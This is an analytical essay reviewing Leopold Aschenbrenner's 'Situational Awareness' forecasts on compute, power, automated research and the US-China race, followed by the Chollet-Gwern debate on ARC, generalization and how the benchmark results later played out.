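Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. On 4 June 2024, about two months after losing that job, he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, and Dwarkesh Patel released their interview about it the same day. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 AI would work as a "drop-in remote worker", able to take on a project, ask for feedback and revise its work as a colleague would, which is roughly what he means by AGI. He based the date mostly on extending existing trends.

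### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner combines two trends. The compute that went into the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for almost a decade, a factor of 3.2. Better algorithms had contributed about as much again, because each year the same compute produced a better model. Multiplying the two gives what he calls effective compute:

E(t) = E₀ × 10^(0.5t) × 10^(0.5t) = E₀ × 10^t

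where E₀ is the compute GPT-4 used and t is the number of years since it finished training in 2022. By 2027 effective compute has grown 100,000-fold. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027 or 2028. The formula doesn't show that 100,000 times the effective compute buys such a jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, warned in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* against taking the school comparisons too literally.

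Aschenbrenner also thought the trend could break if labs ran out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, half of the 30 trillion in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Repeating text stops helping after about 16 passes. He estimated that this was enough for a model with at most 100 times GPT-4's effective compute, which is only two years of growth on his trend. After that, progress would depend on models learning from their own attempts through RL.

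The third part of the forecast is "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He thought test-time compute mattered most. Citing work on game-playing programs, he estimated that letting a model use 10,000 times as many tokens on a problem would help almost as much as making it 3,000 times larger. Douglas had expected agents to come from more reliable individual steps. Aschenbrenner thought models could get there faster by learning a few habits, such as planning first and noticing their own mistakes. Patel asked why this should be easy when evolution took so long to produce deliberate thought, and Chollet raised related doubts the same month. Aschenbrenner guessed it would take six months to three years.

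In June, Aschenbrenner said the sign to look for in a year's time was a model that could think coherently for a few thousand tokens. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, three months later, in September 2024. It was trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Aschenbrenner hoped models would go on to work coherently on one problem for months, but that ability came more gradually. In 2026, Chen and colleagues' agents still started each attempt from scratch.

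### The trillion-dollar cluster

In section IIIa of *Situational Awareness*, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", Aschenbrenner applies the compute trend to the largest training cluster, the group of connected chips on which a lab trains its biggest model. The trend is half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten every two years.

| Year | Chips, in H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparison |
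|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | over 20% of US electricity production |

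The first row is based on outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 of the newer H100s. An H100 costs about $25,000, and chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, so the whole cluster would cost about $500 million. For power, Aschenbrenner assumes one kilowatt per H100.

At those prices, 100 million H100s would cost $5 trillion. He lowers this to $1 trillion by assuming that compute per dollar improves by about 35% a year. Over the full eight years, that rate would cut the cost to about $450 billion, so the $1 trillion figure is rough even on his own assumptions. He calls the table a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

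The forecast also requires enough revenue to pay for the computing power. OpenAI's annual revenue rate had doubled in six months to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner extrapolated this growth to $10 billion by early 2025, and to $100 billion for a single large technology company by mid-2026, though doubling every six months from $2 billion would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026. He thought a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because what people will pay for a tool often has little to do with how much more productive it makes them, but he also expected AI to make a lot of money.

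Microsoft passed the first milestone in January 2025, when it reported AI revenue at an annual rate of $13 billion. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That matches the amount Aschenbrenner forecast, at about the time he forecast it, but it took two companies, and neither was one of the technology giants he had in mind.

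### Dylan Patel and Jon Y on what the industry could build

In October 2024 Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and Jon Y, who makes the YouTube semiconductor channel Asianometry. SemiAnalysis was one of Aschenbrenner's sources for the size of GPT-4's cluster, so the two forecasts share some evidence. But Dylan Patel also follows building permits, power contracts and chip orders, which makes him a better guide than Aschenbrenner to the next year or two.

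Patel put the largest cluster of 2024 at 100,000 chips, which matches the table. For the end of 2025 he expected 300,000 to 500,000 chips, each two to three times as fast, or about a million H100 equivalents, a year earlier than Aschenbrenner had forecast. He expected Microsoft to have a one-gigawatt site in 2026 and two to three gigawatts across several locations.

Construction was slower than either man expected, at least at first. In mid-2025 the largest clusters that xAI and Meta had disclosed held between 100,000 and 200,000 H100-class chips, compared with about 300,000 on Aschenbrenner's trend line. Spending was closer to his forecast. He projected that total AI investment would double each year from $150 billion in 2024, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, though some of that was not for AI.

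Dylan Patel also thought a model could use 10^30 operations by 2028 or 2029. That is about 50,000 times GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, though the host called it six orders of magnitude more. A total of 10^30 is hard to reconcile with the table, because ten million H100s, each doing 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, would need about eight years to reach it. Part of the gap arises because his total included post-training and the compute used to produce and check synthetic data, and because he expected labs to keep using their older clusters alongside the new ones.

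He doubted that anyone was planning a single ten-gigawatt site in the US and expected labs to link several smaller ones instead. As evidence he cited more than $10 billion in contracts between Microsoft and fibre companies, and permits to dig between particular data centres. He didn't know how much efficiency a training run loses when it spans several sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published later by the research group Epoch AI, describes a ten-gigawatt run that uses the spare capacity of 23 existing gas plants, with the sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

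### Where the power would come from

Zuckerberg had said on the podcast in April that energy would hold AI back. Dwarkesh Patel recalled to Aschenbrenner that Zuckerberg, talking about gigawatt data centres, had asked whether anyone was going to build another Three Gorges Dam. Aschenbrenner replied that ten gigawatts was already happening and that people had moved on from talking about it. He cited a reported $100 billion project by Microsoft and OpenAI, but when Patel asked whether that meant one gigawatt or ten, he didn't know.

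His stronger argument was that the shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough natural gas to generate about 150 gigawatts. In Situational Awareness he calculates that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, and each would take about two years to build. He blamed permitting rules and the technology companies' own climate pledges for making this look impossible.

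Dylan Patel agreed that the price of electricity hardly mattered. Servers make up about 80% of the cost of owning a cluster and power about 10%, so a company will pay a lot for electricity and won't leave its chips idle at night to save money. The difficulty was getting connected to the grid, and he described how xAI had avoided the wait in Memphis by parking 14 mobile gas generators outside a factory.

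Gas was available, but there weren't enough turbines. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 scorecard, that waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Aschenbrenner had said turbines would be harder to get than gas, but he greatly underestimated how long they would take to get. Patel explains in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that suppliers are slow to expand because a factory for turbines or transformers pays for itself only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years, and nobody can promise that for AI.

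Zuckerberg was right that power would be scarce but too pessimistic about how companies would respond. In June 2025 Meta signed a 20-year contract for the 1.1-gigawatt output of a nuclear plant in Illinois. According to construction schedules Epoch AI had gathered by late 2025, several American AI sites were due to reach a gigawatt during 2026, the year given in Aschenbrenner's table. The bottleneck may now be moving from power to chip production. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel argued that power in the US would not be a problem and that the main limit by 2030 would be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. Aschenbrenner had expected chips to be a smaller constraint than power.

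### A decade of research in a year

Aschenbrenner expected AI research to be one of the first jobs AI took over. By then, he said, companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who might do ten years of work in one. Ten years of algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year is five orders of magnitude, as much as he expected from compute and algorithms together between 2022 and 2027.

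Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the world has perhaps 100 times as many researchers as a century ago but isn't advancing 100 times as fast. He also asked why OpenAI didn't simply hire every genius it could find. Aschenbrenner answered that each new advance normally takes more effort than the last, so progress depends on how fast the effort grows, and with AI researchers it would grow enormously. He added that people take years to train, while a lab can copy its best AI researcher as often as it likes.

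The copies would still have to share the lab's chips, and Douglas had named compute for experiments as a main limit on his own team. Aschenbrenner's answer was that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of years checking the code before each experiment, and so learn more from every run. A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose research speed is

S = C^0.7 × R^0.3

where C is compute for experiments and R is the number of researchers. The 0.7 is the elasticity implied by Douglas's guess about Gemini, and the 0.3 assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the speed. With C fixed, going from 1,000 researchers to 100 million makes research about 32 times faster, which is more than Aschenbrenner needs. But the formula lets thinking replace experiments without limit. If every idea needs a test run of a certain size, most of those researchers will be waiting in a queue. Nobody has data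 from a lab with 100,000 times the usual staff, so the formula is a poor guide at that scale.

Aschenbrenner did expect an intermediate stage in 2026 or 2027, with an automated engineer that lacked research intuition but might double the pace of progress. He expected the remaining gaps to close over the next year or two. The first half of this forecast fits the 2026 tests of research taste fairly well, since models were better at designing experiments than at judging proposals.

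### The race with China

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, could be decisive in a war. He said that in the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years gave the Western coalition a kill ratio of 100 to 1. If superintelligence compressed a century of technological progress into less than a decade, a two-year lead would be worth about as much as the coalition's.

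He concluded from this that China would try to steal model weights and that the labs could not stop it. Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security of any lab, rated itself at level zero on its own scale of zero to four. He also argued that training clusters should be in the US or allied democracies, because a host government such as the United Arab Emirates could copy the weights or seize the chips. He expected the US government to take over the work in some form, from a defence contract to nationalisation, because private companies can't hold off a determined foreign intelligence service.

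Dwarkesh Patel objected that the reason for beating China was to avoid top-down authoritarian rule, so it made little sense to hand the most powerful technology to a government. He preferred to let private companies spread the benefits. Aschenbrenner replied that only two or three companies could afford the clusters, and that one with a six-month lead would leave everyone dependent on the goodwill of its chief executive. He said that people keep nuclear weapons in check with laws, courts and constitutions, and that nobody proposes giving each state its own arsenal. This is a good argument against relying on competition among companies, but a weaker defence of a secret state project, because courts and legislatures would have to keep up with a technology that he expects to change within months.

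He was open to a deal with China, but only once the US was clearly ahead. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because a country that secretly built a few extra warheads gained almost nothing. But near superintelligence, a country that cheated for three months might win outright. With a secure lead, the US could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to use the technology against it.

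Mowshowitz accepted the timelines for the sake of argument but disagreed with much of the rest. He thought Aschenbrenner was dangerously optimistic about keeping superintelligence under control. If Aschenbrenner is wrong about that, hurrying to build it first makes things worse, whoever wins. Mowshowitz also doubted that governments would notice in time. Aschenbrenner expected them to wake up to AI as they had to Covid, but Mowshowitz thought the US government had acted on Covid only when it was too late. He added that a lab might hide its progress to avoid a government takeover. He also thought American unwillingness was more likely than Chinese unwillingness to prevent a deal between the two countries.

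*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a different case against a state-run race. It argues that a US crash programme would push China to sabotage it, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres, and that the mutual threat of sabotage could deter both countries from trying to dominate. Aschenbrenner also recognised that data centres would be exposed, but concluded that the US would have to protect them by threatening nuclear retaliation. The best reply to the paper is that deterrence requires each side to see what the other is building. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that China could easily hide a data centre of several gigawatts among its other heavy industry, for example by converting an aluminium plant.

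He also thought China could build a gigawatt site in about six months. China was short of chips and had spread them across many companies. Nvidia could still legally sell it more than a million H20s a year, because the H20 met the US limits on performance. If the government put all those chips in one place, it could match any single American lab by 2025 or 2026. Jon Y worried that centralising would put a bureaucrat in charge and create a single point of failure.

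Dylan Patel thought the US export controls were backwards because they let China buy equipment that could make better chips than Nvidia was allowed to sell it. Jon Y doubted that any controls could stop Chinese chipmaking, though they did make it less efficient. Small flaws compound over the many steps of making a chip, as errors do in the agents Douglas described. Jon Y said that a thousand steps with a 98 or 99% success rate each would give an overall yield of 40%. A 40% yield actually requires about 99.9% per step, and at 99% almost no chips would survive.

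By late 2026 the US government had not taken over the leading labs. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a value of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The US had also begun talks with China without the secure lead that Aschenbrenner wanted first. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported an official dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). These talks are evidence that the two sides can negotiate while the race is close, but they don't yet show whether one of them would cheat, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry.

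### The dismissal and the fund

Aschenbrenner gave Dwarkesh Patel his account of how he lost his job at OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft badly inadequate, and after a serious security incident he sent it to some board members. He received a formal warning for this. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, because he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers. He says this was normal practice at the company and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He says the company also told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned.

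An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

In the same episode Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm, backed by Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, that would bet on AGI arriving before 2030. Starting the firm shows that he believed his forecast, but it also gave him a financial reason to want others to believe it. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the fund's top priority was to avoid ruinous losses, and that it could be right about AGI and still get the timing wrong.

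In July 2026 the fund, also called Situational Awareness, came close to doing just that. It had borrowed heavily to buy AI stocks, and when they fell it had to sell most or all of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel. It lost 65% after fees that quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Hedgeweek, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the fund managed more than $20 billion before the crisis, but Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, citing CNBC, gives a peak of $45 billion. Both reports put it at about $10 billion in November 2026, mostly in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. A fund with that much debt can fail in a bad month even if its forecast for the decade is right, so the losses are better evidence about the risks of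 borrowing than about AGI.

### How the dates have held up

Aschenbrenner expected models smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and models as smart as the best experts by 2027 or 2028. The first forecast looks correct when judged by test questions. He had predicted that models would master a benchmark of difficult science questions within a generation or two, and Dubach reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3%. The second forecast isn't due yet, but other forecasters' predictions have moved closer to it.

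*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reports that all its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The earliest of their previous forecasts gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

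If they are right, Aschenbrenner's date will be correct, but part of his reasoning will be wrong. His best guess was that AGI would take a cluster of about ten gigawatts, and his own table doesn't show one that large until 2028.

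## What language models can learn: Chollet in June, Gwern in November

Aschenbrenner's dates depend on language models learning to do work they have never seen before. On 11 June 2024, a week after that episode, Patel released an interview with François Chollet, a Google researcher who thought scaling would never give them this ability. Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and in 2019 published ARC, a set of grid puzzles meant to test how well a person or machine learns something new.

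### Fetching programs and building them

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is an invented example, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
4 0 0    0 0 0     0 2 0    0 0 0     3 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 0 0 -> 0 2 0     0 0 6 -> ? ? ?
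0 0 0    4 0 0     0 7 0    0 7 0     3 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Coloured cells fall until they land on the floor or on another cell. In the answer, the two 3s are stacked in the left column and the 6 is in the bottom right corner. Solving this puzzle takes only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting and a sense of how objects move, which children have by about age four. Each real puzzle is supposed to have its own rule, so remembering this one shouldn't help with the next.

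In Patel's *Francois Chollet*, Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a task, and a system that has seen enough examples can reach any level of skill from memory. Intelligence is the ability to master an unfamiliar task quickly from very little data. Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs, and the model fetches the one that fits the prompt. A model that had seen many falling-block puzzles could fetch the rule above. Otherwise it would have to build the rule from simpler steps, such as taking a column, removing the empty cells and putting them back on top. Chollet calls this program synthesis, and he thought language models were very bad at it.

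Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with a shift of nine, even though the method is the same. Scaling gives a model more programs to retrieve. He expected this to keep raising benchmark scores and to remain useful, without making the model more intelligent.

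His remedy was to search for the right program. The searcher starts with a list of basic operations, tries combinations of them, and keeps one that turns every example input into its output. Two or three examples are enough, but the number of combinations explodes. With b operations and programs of n steps, there are

b^n

candidates. Researchers working on ARC typically used 100 to 200 operations, and with 100, there are 10^20 possible ten-step programs. Chollet wanted a neural network to suggest the next step and judge whether a half-built program was worth continuing. If the network could narrow each step to three options, only about 59,000 candidates would be left. AlphaZero searches for chess moves in much the same way.

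### Patel's objections

Patel brought up Douglas's example from March, in which Gemini learned an obscure language from a grammar book and a dictionary. Because the language wasn't in its training data, Patel saw this as learning on the fly. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. That reply is hard to test, because a sceptic can say it about any success. His better reply was that if pre-training gave models a general ability to learn, they would do well on ARC, whose puzzles are far simpler than a language.

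Patel also argued that generalization is a matter of degree. GPT-4 could solve school mathematics problems that GPT-2 couldn't. Small networks sometimes memorize the answers to a set of sums and then, with more training, learn the rule behind them, a change researchers call grokking. Patel asked why bigger models shouldn't keep learning more general rules, from rules for one task to rules for learning any task.

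Chollet conceded that language models generalize to some extent, because they have a limited number of parameters and must compress what they learn into reusable pieces. He also agreed that they were on the early part of a spectrum. But he thought they would get stuck there, because a neural network is a curve fitted to data and works only near that data. He didn't say how near, so his case depended heavily on the ARC scores.

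Patel asked when, during a working day, a Google programmer does something that a model could not do by fetching a template. Chollet answered that an employer would probably notice the difference on the first day, since programming means solving new problems. But he also said that memorization could automate almost anything that doesn't change, and that this might include many jobs. If it does, Aschenbrenner could be right about drop-in remote workers even if Chollet is right about intelligence. Chollet's one prediction about jobs was that there would be more software engineers in five years, which would be June 2029.

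### A million-dollar test

The same day, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, worth a little over $1 million. The first team to score 85% would win $500,000. Another $100,000 would go to that year's top scores and best paper, and winners had to publish their methods. Each entry had 12 hours to attempt 100 hidden puzzles on an older Nvidia chip. Entries had no internet access, which ruled out GPT-4 and other closed models.

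Jack Cole had already reached 35% with a language model of only 240 million parameters. Cole trained it on millions of computer-generated puzzles, then fine-tuned a separate version for each test puzzle. According to Chollet, such a model gets only 1 or 2% without this fine-tuning. He called the method a shallow form of program synthesis, because the extra training recombines programs the model already holds. The result also gives Patel's side some support, since Cole kept the language model and let it continue learning during the test.

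Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year. Patel asked whether such a score would mean that AGI was on track. Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes," provided that the developers had not trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test.

Days later, Ryan Greenblatt reported a score of 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how he had the model write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the puzzle's examples, picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their output, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. He then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that got every example right. The corrections alone raised the score from 37% to 50%, and each time the number of programs doubled, the score rose by about three percentage points.

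The test used 100 puzzles from ARC's public evaluation set, not the hidden set that counted for the prize. The public puzzles were on GitHub, so GPT-4o had probably seen them in training, though Greenblatt doubted this explained much of the result. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the contest, later credited him with 43% using 2,048 programs per puzzle.

Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must be learning something from the examples in its prompt, because 6,000 random Python programs would not include the right answer. This is good evidence against Chollet's claim that models only retrieve what they have memorized. It is much weaker evidence against the hybrid system he proposed as a remedy, since a language model that writes programs for a computer to check is close to that hybrid. Chollet had told Patel in the interview that using a code interpreter was legitimate.

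Patel had also doubted the claim that average people score about 85%, and had asked for someone to replicate it. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 online workers on 800 puzzles in *H-ARC*, allowing three attempts at each. The workers averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder evaluation set. The older figure, 83.8%, came from *Fast and flexible* (2021), which had used only 40 puzzles from the training set. So Patel was right to doubt the claim, and the prize threshold was probably higher than the average worker would score. But 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person, even though only about ten people tried each. LeGris and colleagues also compared people with Greenblatt's method on the evaluation set, allowing two attempts, and found that people solved 225 puzzles that the program missed, while the program solved two that every person missed.

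### Two readings of o3

OpenAI's o3 passed 80% on ARC in December 2024, six months after the interview. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports its results on 100 puzzles that were not public. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%, at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. A person would solve one for roughly $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of ARC's public training set, or about 300 puzzles. This was far less help than Cole's model had, though ARC Prize had not measured how much difference the training made.

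On one reading, Chollet lost the argument. His one-year forecast failed, at least at the higher spending level. In June, Patel had also told him that optimists expected labs to use RL to teach language models to reason step by step, and considered this fairly straightforward. Chollet replied that it was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI did it three months later with o1-preview, sooner than even Aschenbrenner had guessed.

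Chollet gave the other interpretation in the ARC Prize post. He treats the reasoning that o3 writes out as a program in plain English. In his view, o3 searches many possible chains of reasoning, guided by the underlying language model. GPT-4o had scored only 5%, and he argued that no amount of extra compute would have raised GPT-4 to o3's score. Later results support him on this point. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5, a newer model without this kind of reasoning, scored 0% on the next version of ARC.

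Chollet, who admitted he was speculating about how o3 worked, noted two ways in which it differed from what he had proposed. First, o3 wrote its plans in English, which a computer can't run, so another model had to judge whether they were right, and that judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems. Second, o3 depended on examples of human reasoning, whereas AlphaZero taught itself to play.

Chollet was right that scaling up the models of 2023 would not be enough, but he badly misjudged how hard it would be to add what they lacked. His theory also becomes harder to test if any long chain of reasoning counts as program search, because the claim that AGI needs program search then rules out very little.

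Chollet changed his mind about the models. He wrote that o3 had fixed the basic limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they know while working on a problem. He still didn't consider it AGI, because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy. By his new standard, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Harder versions

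ARC Prize kept creating such tasks. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires solvers to combine rules in new ways. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal. ARC Prize also counts how many actions they need, because efficient learners need fewer tries. The November 2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | An early score | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
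|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1–2% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 100% |

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for about five years, but ARC-AGI-3 for only months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan its moves, which is close to what Chollet meant by building a program on the fly.

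The 99.9% score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for basing its claims on the higher score. The criticism is only partly fair, because people remember their own reasoning while they play, and The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as the company hasn't designed them for the test.

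Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize disagreed, pointing out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its position is consistent with Chollet's answer in 2024, when he said only that a high score would possibly put AI on the path to AGI.

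Explicit program search has also improved, mostly by becoming cheaper. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That supports Chollet's view that the two methods complement each other, but general-purpose language models have done far better without his explicit search. Yi-Chia Chen may have won the contest's first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (6 December 2026).

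### Gwern's theory

Patel interviewed Gwern Branwen in August 2024 and released the episode in November. Branwen didn't want to publish any audio or video, so Patel re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, and replaced Painter with an avatar. The transcript on gwern.net, Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, includes notes in square brackets, some of which were added after 2024.

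Branwen's theory is that intelligence is nothing more than search over Turing machines, which are idealized computer programs. A brain or neural network learns by searching for small programs that solve particular problems. With more compute, it can search through more and longer programs. Fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, comes from recombining the programs it has found, without a master algorithm directing them.

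Patel objected that his smart friends seem to have more general horsepower, not a longer list of tricks. Branwen answered that horsepower is just compute, which lets them search more. A bracketed note adds that, similarly, a newer graphics chip trains smarter networks than an old one only because it does the same multiplications faster. Branwen also argued that no injury to a single spot in the brain removes fluid intelligence, and that researchers can usually extract from a large network a small one that does a specific task equally well. The second point fits Branwen's theory but doesn't rule out Chollet's, since Chollet also thinks large models contain many small programs.

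Chollet and Branwen both describe intelligence in terms of programs, and both think insects do well without much of it because evolution has written their behaviour into their genes. Chollet thinks memory and intelligence are separate, so a bigger memory can't produce intelligence by itself. Branwen disagrees, and thinks a large enough search during training finds both the programs and the ways of combining them.

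GPT-3 was Branwen's crucial test of scaling because it was one of the largest scale-ups in the history of neural networks and wasn't built for one narrow task. If scaling didn't work, its results should have been unimpressive. A chart near the start of OpenAI's paper convinced him that scaling worked by showing the model picking up tasks from a few examples in its prompt. But Chollet told Patel that GPT-3 scored zero when people tried it on ARC the same year. ARC measures learning from a few examples, so GPT-3 had some of this ability but not enough to solve even simple unfamiliar puzzles.

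The results since then favour Branwen on whether language models need a separate component. OpenAI raised its ARC score from 5% with GPT-4o to 87.5% with o3 mainly by training a language model to reason and giving it more compute for each puzzle, and it did not need Chollet's library of operations. But Branwen's theory is a weak guide to what a lab should fund, because it counts more pre-training, more RL and more test-time compute all as "more search", and these gave very different results on ARC.

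Patel asked Branwen why models that could write all the individual pieces of a program couldn't do a software engineer's job. Branwen said labs were hardly training them to act as agents. Labs trained them on text that people had produced, which lacked the record of actions and rewards that RL needs. According to a bracketed note added later, labs have since begun serious RL, which still relies on strong pre-trained models. Schulman had proposed much the same training in May.

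### New ideas and learning on the job

Mathematics gives stronger evidence than grid puzzles about whether AI can only retrieve what it has stored. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and judged that the proof contains a completely new construction. A model can't retrieve a construction that didn't exist before. Chollet could still say that the model assembled it from known pieces, but he defines reasoning as this kind of assembly.

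Models do worse on work without a clear test of success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This fits Douglas's point about taste and ARC Prize's observation about o1 that accuracy keeps rising with compute as long as something outside the model can check the answer. A proof checker or an ARC puzzle's examples can do that, but nothing comparable exists for deciding which finding in a report matters most.

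Patel's view moved closer to Chollet's, though for a different reason. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), he argued that the main obstacle was continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job through practice. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. In a December 2025 essay, he added that labs were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, which would make little sense if models could soon learn those skills for themselves.

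This is close to what Chollet said about frozen models in June 2024, when Patel argued the other side. The saxophone comparison also fits Chen and colleagues' agents, which relied on a file of notes. But the agents' success suggests that notes can accomplish more than Patel's comparison implies. Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% also suggests this, because it came from keeping more of the model's reasoning without changing its parameters. But an ARC game is short, and Patel was asking about an employee who is better at the job after six months.
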